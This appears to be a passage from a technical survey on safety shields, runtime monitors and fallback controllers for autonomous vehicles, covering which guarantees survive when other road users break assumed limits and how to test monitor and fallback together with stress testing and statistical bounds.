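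A k-resilient follower has the advantage of not needing to detect the violation. It chooses its action from the gap and the two speeds, so a slow model monitor doesn't delay it.

### Ranking states by the violations they can withstand

A shield normally treats all states in the winning region alike, although some are much closer to failure. In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) label each state with the number of disturbances outside the model that the controller can withstand from there. They count disturbances over the whole run, whereas Huang and colleagues restart the count after a recovery.

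The computation works backwards from failure:

1. States from which the controller loses without any disturbance get 0.
2. If one disturbance can lead from a state to another with value r, the state gets at most r + 1.
3. If the opponent can force play into a state with value r, or the controller can't win without passing through one, the earlier state gets at most r.
4. The last two steps repeat until no value changes.

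A state with value 1 is winning but can't withstand any disturbance, and a state with value 3 can withstand two. States that never receive a number can withstand any finite number of disturbances, and some of them can withstand infinitely many.

The method adds only a polynomial amount of work to solving the original game. Neider and colleagues developed it for events such as a failed actuator, but a designer could represent another agent's forbidden moves in the same way. When several actions are safe, the shield could then select one that leads to a state with a higher value.

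### Recovery transitions and robust synthesis

Recovery transitions are easier to add. The designer first computes an ordinary controller, then adds responses to those violations after which the controller can still fulfil its guarantees if the environment returns to its assumptions. Bloem and colleagues note that the controller doesn't change its normal behaviour to make such recoveries possible. In the two-car example, it would still drive 18.3 m behind the leader, where it may be unable to recover from a violation.

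Robust synthesis produces controllers that limit the damage when an assumption is violated, though some guarantees will still fail. Suppose a system must grant two kinds of request but never both at once, and its designer assumed that the two never arrive together. If they do, a standard controller may ignore all later requests, while a robust one skips one request and then continues as before.

*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) extends a synthesis tool so that a finite number of safety-assumption violations causes only a finite number of safety-guarantee violations. This property is useful for a bus arbiter but almost worthless for collision avoidance, where a single guarantee violation is a crash.

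The designer of a moving system therefore needs a measure of how bad a failure is. If the leader brakes at 8.1 m/s², a follower at 18.3 m with no braking reserve hits it at 1.9 m/s. If the leader brakes at 9.5 m/s², the impact speed is 6.9 m/s. The leader's excess over the 8 m/s² limit is 15 times as large in the second case, and the impact energy, which grows with the square of speed, is about 13 times as high. The damage, measured as energy, is therefore roughly proportional to the violation, as robust synthesis demands. However, even a very small violation causes some damage unless the follower has a margin.

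*Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) combines both ideas. Its controllers are guaranteed to keep their commitments under a relaxed assumption, and to keep them as much as possible whatever the environment does.

### Newer results

The aims can conflict, because a controller may keep as many guarantees as possible by obstructing other agents. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) combines robustness with a ban on obstruction. In its example, a cleaning robot has to keep returning to every room, provided that every door keeps opening. A standard controller may stop cleaning altogether if one door stays shut, or park the robot beside a door so that the door can't open.

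Krishna and colleagues compute a strategy in advance for every possible set of working doors. Each strategy takes the robot to as many rooms as those doors allow and never prevents a door from opening. At run time, a monitor for each door estimates how likely the door is to keep opening. The robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities weighted by these estimates. They prove that the robot almost surely settles on the best strategy in the long run.

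The proof holds only if the robot's actions do not affect which doors keep opening, as long as it blocks none of them, and the time between openings has an upper limit. The number of strategies doubles with each door, so ten doors require 1,024.

In tests, the method settled within a few hundred steps, which takes a few minutes at two steps per second. That is fast enough to restore progress but far too slow to prevent a collision.

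*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded samples to compute a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. The shield keeps the chance of failure below a threshold for every possibility in that set. This protects against errors in estimating how other agents behave, but the guarantee still depends on those agents not changing their behavior after the samples are recorded.

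### Guarantees that don't need the broken assumption

For a moving system, the safest guarantees after a violation are those whose proofs never relied on the assumption that failed.

One guarantee that survives is safety up to the violation, because the loop invariant held in every earlier cycle and nothing that happens later changes that. An investigator can therefore rule out the shield's model as the cause of a collision that came before any violation, and the fault must lie in the sensors, the software or the protected car itself.

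Limits on the protected car's own actions can also survive, for instance that it never exceeds the speed limit or never accelerates at more than 3 m/s². They depend on no one else, but the designer has to keep them out of the implication:

Own ∧ (Ass → Gua)

Here Own stands for the limits on the car's own actions. If these limits are part of Gua, they lapse with the rest of Gua at the first violation. The designer also has to check that the car can always obey them, even in an emergency. For example, a ban on braking harder than 6 m/s² would prevent the follower from using its reserve.

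Other guarantees survive because they depend on only some of the assumptions. If the model limits the leader's acceleration to 3 m/s² and the leader accelerates at 5 m/s², a monitor that checks the full model reports a violation. But the formula for the required gap doesn't use that limit, so the follower is as safe as before.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) describes a simple way to find such cases in a GR(1) specification, which is to delete one assumption and check whether a controller still exists. Ehlers and Raman use this check to find superfluous assumptions, but a designer can also use it in advance to delete, one at a time, the assumptions that another agent might break and test which guarantees a controller could still enforce together. The result applies only if the current state is also winning under the reduced specification.

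### When margin remains and when it doesn't

The guarantee of not colliding with the violator usually depends on the broken limit. It survives only if the current state lies in the winning region for a wider limit and the violator respects that limit from then on, as the example of the follower at 18.3 m showed. The recoverability theorems don't help a car outside that region, because they cover only a fallback that acts before the forbidden motion.

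Progress is often the next guarantee to be lost, because the fallback may end in a standstill. Repairing the specification online can later restore part of this guarantee.

### Legal safety and passive safety

When a designer can no longer promise to avoid every collision, a weaker promise may still hold. Koschi and Althoff argue that absolute safety is impossible, since anyone can drive into the back of an automated car. They define legal safety as never causing an accident, which would prevent all collisions if every road user were legally safe.

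Legal safety survives another driver's violation of the shield's assumptions only if that driver also broke the law, because an assumed limit may differ from a legal duty. Suppose a developer assumed that the leading car would brake at no more than 8 m/s², and it brakes at 9.5 m/s². The leader has broken the shield's assumption but stayed within the German rule's 10 m/s². If the automated car behind then hits it, that car was following too closely and is probably at fault. Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that a collision for which the automated car is responsible may become inevitable when others depart from its prediction.

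Passive safety requires only that the car is at rest if a collision happens. It doesn't depend on who is at fault, and it removes the protected car's contribution to the impact. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 3.8 s to stop from 20 m/s and 1.3 s from 5 m/s, so passive safety still requires some limit on how soon others can reach it. The follower that hits its leader at 6.9 m/s has also lost this guarantee.

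Legal safety and passive safety don't imply each other. A car that another driver hits from the side may be legally safe, but it isn't passively safe if it was moving. A car that stops in the fast lane for no reason may be passively safe, but it would share the blame for a pile-up behind it.

### Freedom from blame

Responsibility-sensitive safety turns blame into a calculation. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, wrote out the rules formally for cars on a straight road. For a collision in one lane, the calculation is roughly as follows:

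1. Find the moment before the crash when the distance last became too short. This is the blame time.
2. Check the rear car from then on. It may accelerate only up to a limit during its response time, and must then brake at no less than an agreed rate.
3. Check the front car. It must not brake harder than its own limit.
4. Any car that broke its rules between the blame time and the crash is responsible.

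When the follower is 18.3 m behind and the leader brakes at 9.5 m/s², blame depends on the chosen braking limit, even though the cars move the same way in either case. If the limit is 8 m/s², the distance was safe until the leader braked, and the follower then responded as required, so the leader is to blame. If the limit is 10 m/s², the required gap was 23.3 m. The follower had been too close all along without braking, so it is to blame.

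Hasuo gives the main argument for a guarantee based on blame. Manufacturers face large and unclear liabilities, and a rule that a car is not responsible as long as it keeps to the principles would define where their liability ends. Other road users can also rely on a car that keeps to published rules. Koschi and Althoff add that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and that most probabilistic methods offer none.

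A proof also avoids the problem of collecting enough data. Roohi and colleagues repeat a calculation from the original proposal for responsibility-sensitive safety, which found that 1,000 people would have to drive day and night for 114 years to show by driving alone that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours. They would have to start again after every change to the software. This argument supports any guarantee based on proof, so it is not a reason to prefer guarantees about blame.

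Roohi and colleagues also show that the central theorem guarantees little. Under the theorem, whoever follows the rules is not responsible for an accident, but this follows directly from the definition of responsibility, so rules that prevented no accidents could satisfy the theorem too. Ruling this out would require a proof that every accident has at least one responsible party, which they leave as an open problem.

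Their other objection is that the original safe distance allows for a car's response time but assumes the car knows the other car's speed immediately. At 20 m/s, a follower whose information is half a second old travels another 10 m before it responds. Two cars that keep to the original distance could then collide. They might also calculate different blame times for the same crash, because each sees the other late.

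The rules require the follower to use any braking reserve it has to avoid a crash, even when the leader is at fault, but they do not require the manufacturer to provide a reserve.

This kind of guarantee is worth having as a minimum because it constrains the one vehicle the designer controls. But it is a poor measure of a fallback, since a car can hit someone at full speed without being at fault. Manufacturers who report the guarantee should also report how severe collisions are when others break the assumed limits, and they should not be the only ones who choose those limits.

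### Guarantees about the other agents

When one driver violates an assumption, the guarantees about everyone else often still hold. Koschi and Althoff's software treats each road user separately. If a van speeds, its predicted positions can spread while those of a cyclist on the other side of the road stay the same, so a path that avoided the cyclist before still does.

Guarantees that depend on joint effort are more fragile. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, use a safety margin h that is positive as long as the agents are safe. The margin may shrink at a rate of at most α(h), which falls to zero as the margin runs out. Each of N agents gets an equal share of this allowance, adjusted by a responsibility term γ. Leaving out motion that no agent controls, agent i has to satisfy

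contribution of i to the change in h ≥ −α(h)/N + γᵢ

and the γ terms must add up to at least zero. If every agent meets its condition, adding the conditions together proves that the whole group is safe.

Suppose two agents may together reduce the margin by 5 m/s, with equal shares of 2.5 m/s. If one uses 4 m/s, the proof holds only if the other uses at most 1 m/s. Cosner and colleagues learn the shares from recorded human driving. Assuming the worst that every other agent could do would protect against an agent exceeding its share, but it is too cautious for ordinary traffic.

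In practice a shield applies one condition to each pair of agents, so a violator breaks only the conditions for its own pairs. The protected car's response can still endanger other cars. Suppose a third car follows 22 m behind the protected car, both at 20 m/s, and its driver reacts within one second and brakes at 6 m/s². That gap is enough if the protected car also brakes at 6 m/s². But if the protected car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start to avoid the car ahead, the third car hits it at 8.7 m/s. No way of braking avoids both collisions, because the protected car has to stop within 29.4 m of starting to brake to miss the car ahead, but has to take at least 31.3 m to give the third car enough room.

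The designer can prevent this by including the emergency response in the model of the car behind from the beginning. The protected car would then have to act earlier when another car follows closely, for instance by leaving a longer gap ahead of it.

A violator can also cause other people to exceed the limits assumed for them, as the Nissan did when it threw a pedestrian into the Cruise robotaxi's lane. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light may force a third car to swerve into an oncoming lane, which the shield's assumptions had ruled out. After a violation that involves contact or forces others to react, the shield should therefore widen the limits for everyone nearby, not only for the violator.

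### Conditions for each guarantee

| Guarantee | Condition for surviving a violation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No collision before the violation | Always survives | Bloem and colleagues |
| Limits on the car's own actions | The designer states them outside the implication, and the car can always obey them | Bloem and colleagues, applied to a moving car |
| Guarantees that don't use the broken assumption | A controller for them still exists without the assumption, from the present state | Ehlers and Raman |
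| No collision during up to k violations | Violations stay within the planned size, with enough time to recover between groups | Huang and colleagues |
| No collision with the violator | The state lies in the wider winning region, and the violator respects the wider limit | Feng and colleagues |
| No collision with other agents | They are not reacting to the violator, and the fallback stays within what they rely on | Cosner and colleagues, extended to fallbacks |
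| Legal safety | The violator also broke a legal duty, and the protected car broke none | Koschi and Althoff |
| Passive safety | The car can stop before anyone reaches it | Koschi and Althoff |
| Freedom from blame | The car has followed the rules since the distance became too short | Roohi and colleagues |
| Progress | The remaining assumptions are enough, and the others don't work against the car | Krishna and colleagues |

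## Testing the monitor and the fallback together

Many of the guarantees that still hold after an assumption is violated depend on the monitor reporting the violation in time and the fallback still working then. A designer can prove properties of each part under stated assumptions, but only tests show how the real sensors, software and brakes behave. Those tests have to run both parts together because some failures don't appear when each runs alone.

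### What to measure

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of learned models that predict the consequences of actions. It divides response time into detection delay, from the start of the hazard to the first usable alert, and intervention delay, from that alert until the fallback takes effect. In the two-car example, the follower's two delays can total at most 1.54 s when the leader brakes at 9.5 m/s².

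A tester needs at least five figures:

- the share of violations that the monitor misses
- the number of false alarms per hour of driving
- the share of violations that it reports before the last moment at which the fallback can work
- the share of alarms at which the car can still carry out the fallback, for instance because the lane it would swerve into is free
- the harm that needless fallbacks do.

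False alarms per hour are more informative than false alarms per check. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks will raise 36 an hour.

The system's overall success rate is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of violations and reports 90% of those in time, and the fallback then works in 95% of those cases. The system protects the car in only about 85% of violations, although a test of detection alone would give 99%.

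A needless emergency stop can cause a crash, because a driver close behind may hit the protected car. In the earlier example of 1,000 hard stops, the lower alarm threshold caught about four more violations but added about 87 false alarms. The lower threshold is better only if catching one more violation prevents more harm than about 20 needless fallbacks cause.

The fallback can also be unnecessary even when the alarm is correct, as in the minority of Sinha and colleagues' runs where the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway.

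### One fault in both parts

Suppose the follower uses one radar both for ordinary braking and for monitoring the leader, and a fault delays the radar's data by half a second. The leader brakes at 9.5 m/s², and the monitor averages the leader's braking over one second. In a test of the monitor alone, it reports after 1.42 s instead of 0.92 s. It passes because the deadline is 1.54 s.

But the deadline is only valid if the follower starts ordinary braking after 0.5 s. With late data, it travels another 10 m at full speed before starting to brake at 1 s, and even braking at 8 m/s² from then on can't prevent a collision. A follower that switches to harder braking at 1.42 s hits the stationary leader at 11 m/s. With a working radar and no monitor, it would have hit the leader at 6.9 m/s.

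*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends checking for this kind of common-cause failure, such as when a sensor and the component that guards against its errors rely on similar input data. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) also lists shared power, processors, memory, communication and timing as possible causes. A second copy of the same component offers little protection against a design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that different algorithms or types of sensor have fewer failures in common. Sinha and colleagues' aircraft avoids a shared camera failure because its fallback, braking to a stop, doesn't need the camera.

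To find faults that the monitor and the fallback share, a tester should corrupt the input they both use and then run the whole system. Wang and colleagues also recommend delaying alerts, disabling the monitor and making the backup controller unavailable. In the Cruise collision, the car misjudged the location of the impact and chose its fallback based on that error. A test that gave the car correct information about the impact would not have revealed the problem.

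### Two joint studies

Few studies measure the whole chain. Wang and colleagues found no evaluation that combined physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from faulty software updates under one definition of the hazard. Two other studies from 2026 at least test monitors together with the responses they trigger.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks, which took camera images and written instructions as input. They saved the complete state of the simulation at short intervals so that they could return to any saved moment and compare letting the arm carry on with first running a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm paused and pulled back.

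For each failed run, they looked for the last saved moment at which the arm still had at least a 50% chance of success. In one set of 66 failures, 14 had such a moment if the arm carried on, and 34 did if it could also use the recovery routine. In the other 32, the arm had less than a 50% chance at every saved moment with either response, so a faster monitor would not have helped.

When the only option was to carry on, every monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and a recoverable moment. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems, because for one of the two networks, the chance to recover often disappeared so early that an alarm at a random time would have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

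Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it stops and restarts the task after each alarm. In simplified form, the break-even rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × s/c

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor detects, s is the average saving from stopping a failing run early, and c is the average cost of a needless restart. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. With p at 13.7% and d at 88%, a detected failure saved only 0.09 times the cost of a reset, while a needless restart cost 1.24 times as much as a reset. The break-even rate was therefore 1.0% of successful runs. The actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without the monitor.

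The monitors did better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But acting on the alarms did not clearly cost less than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons.

These numbers don't transfer to cars. Every failure in these tests was a task that ran out of time, so stopping early saved only time. A fallback that prevents a crash saves far more, which raises the break-even rate. But violations on the road are much rarer than failures were in these tests, which lowers it.

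The second study, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, put faults into a simulated car's own route commands, not into other drivers' behaviour. It examined 30 runs that failed despite the monitor. The fallback had started in all 30 but was not enough, and detection was late or absent in only nine. In the other 21, a stronger fallback would probably have helped more than a better monitor. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30 runs, which left the fallback less room to manoeuvre.

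### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest test feeds recorded sensor data to the monitor and counts the alarms. Recordings contain real noise, map errors and ordinary driving, so they give a realistic alarm rate, as the drives near Munich did. Someone then has to check each alarm against better data to decide whether it was false.

Severe violations are rare in recordings. If drivers exceed the assumed braking limit once in 1,000 hours, a tester needs 300,000 hours of traffic to collect 300 examples.

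Replay also can't show whether the fallback works, because the other road users don't react to it. If the protected car brakes harder than it did in the recording, the car behind still follows its recorded path and may drive through the protected car.

Aviation researchers avoid both problems by fitting a statistical model to recorded flights and generating new encounters from it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes models based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. Real flights are still needed to check the simulations. The team developing ACAS Xa, a version of ACAS X, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its simulation tools. Pilots later flew with the system for nine months of normal operations, mainly to find out whether its alerts were acceptable.

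### Injecting one violation at a time

In simulation, a tester can make another agent break one limit by a chosen amount, then repeat the run with a larger or longer violation. The table shows this for the two-car example, in which both cars start at 20 m/s with a gap of 18.3 m. The monitor raises an alarm when the leader's average braking over one second exceeds 8.75 m/s², and the follower then increases its braking from 6 to 8 m/s². The figures don't include sensor noise or any delay in the brakes' response.

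| Leader's braking | Alarm after | Harder braking must start within | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 m/s² | Never | 2.43 s | Hits the leader at 4.2 m/s |
| 9 m/s² | 0.97 s | 1.91 s | Stops with 3.4 m to spare |
| 9.5 m/s² | 0.92 s | 1.54 s | Stops with 2.4 m to spare |
| 10 m/s² | 0.88 s | 1.25 s | Stops with 1.6 m to spare |
| 11 m/s² | 0.80 s | 0.82 s | Stops with 0.1 m to spare |
| 12 m/s² | 0.73 s | 0.50 s | Hits the leader at 4.2 m/s |

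The follower survives violations between about 8.75 and 11.1 m/s², but not smaller or larger ones. Testing only at 9.5 m/s² would have missed both limits. Based on the table, adding 2.1 m to the gap should cover every violation too small for the monitor to report.

These boundaries apply to one speed, one gap and one kind of violation. On the road, the car ahead may brake too hard while the car behind follows too closely, and testing such combinations soon takes too many runs. Testing every combination of ten settings for each of five quantities takes 100,000 runs, and repeating any of them with different sensor noise adds more.

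The tester also has to separate collisions that a better fallback could have prevented from unavoidable ones. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) labels a simulated collision avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or enough space ahead to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 m left over. At 20 m/s, the second condition requires 32.3 m. This condition is too strict for car-following because it ignores the distance the leader covers before it stops. If no lane is free, the paper's rule would label the collision behind a leader braking at 9.5 m/s² unavoidable, although the follower can prevent it by braking at 8 m/s² in time.

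### Adaptive stress testing

Trying violations by hand finds only the failures that a tester thinks of. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program controls the environment and learns which disturbances make the system fail. It loses reward for unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method to find near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft equipped with prototypes of ACAS X. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method's use for ships.

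Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. Its reward had three parts:

- zero when it reached a failure
- −10,000, minus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian, if the run ended without a failure
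- a smaller penalty at every other step, which grew with how unusual the disturbance was.

In one experiment, two cars approached the crossing at 11.1 and 12.5 m/s while a pedestrian set out from each side. Coming within 0.5 m counted as a failure. In all 25 failures the search found, the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. Corso and colleagues next added a reward for failures that differed from earlier ones. A pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 new failures, but in four the first car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first.

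In another experiment, a collision counted only if the car had broken the rules of responsibility-sensitive safety for long enough beforehand. The failures found this way were more useful. In one, the car didn't stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise. To test a fallback, however, a tester should search for collisions that were avoidable when the violation began, whoever was to blame.

The search should control the sensor errors as well as the other driver, because the most likely failure may be a moderate violation hidden by noise. The tester has to supply the probabilities that determine which failures count as likely, and good figures for how often drivers break a limit are hard to get. The results also depend on the search method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found likelier failures with deep reinforcement learning than with a tree search. Finding no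 failures therefore doesn't prove that the system is safe. The number of failures found also doesn't show how often they would happen on the road.

### How many tests are enough

To estimate a rate, a tester has to draw violations at random from a stated range and count the failures. In a joint test, a late alarm or a fallback that doesn't work counts as a miss too. If the system misses a share p of violations, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result supports at 95% confidence:

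p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Violations tested without a miss | Miss rate is below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the monitor misses once, a tester needs about 473 tests to support a miss rate below 1%, instead of the 300 needed with no misses. The same approximation works for false alarms, so 300 hours without one support a rate below one per 100 hours.

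The tests have to be independent. Gao and colleagues point out that a run of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial. Repeating a scene with new sensor noise may also add little. If 300 runs consist of 30 scenes repeated ten times each, and the repetitions always agree, the tester has only 30 trials and can claim only that the miss rate is below 9.5%. The results also don't automatically apply to the next version of the software. Wang and colleagues found that most studies test one detector, one switch to a backup controller or one release, and that few follow a system through several updates.

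Random sampling takes too long when failures are very rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that if the chance of a near-collision is one in a billion per encounter, a simulation needs billions of encounters for a reliable estimate. Importance sampling needs fewer because it generates dangerous encounters more often than they actually occur and gives each one less weight in the result.

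Injecting violations also reduces the testing needed. If violations occur once in 1,000 hours of driving and the system fails in at most 1% of them, it fails at most once in 100,000 hours. Showing this by driving alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, whereas 300 injected violations without a failure can support the 1% limit. But the tester still needs a reliable estimate of how often violations occur, and the injected ones have to be as varied and severe as those on the road.
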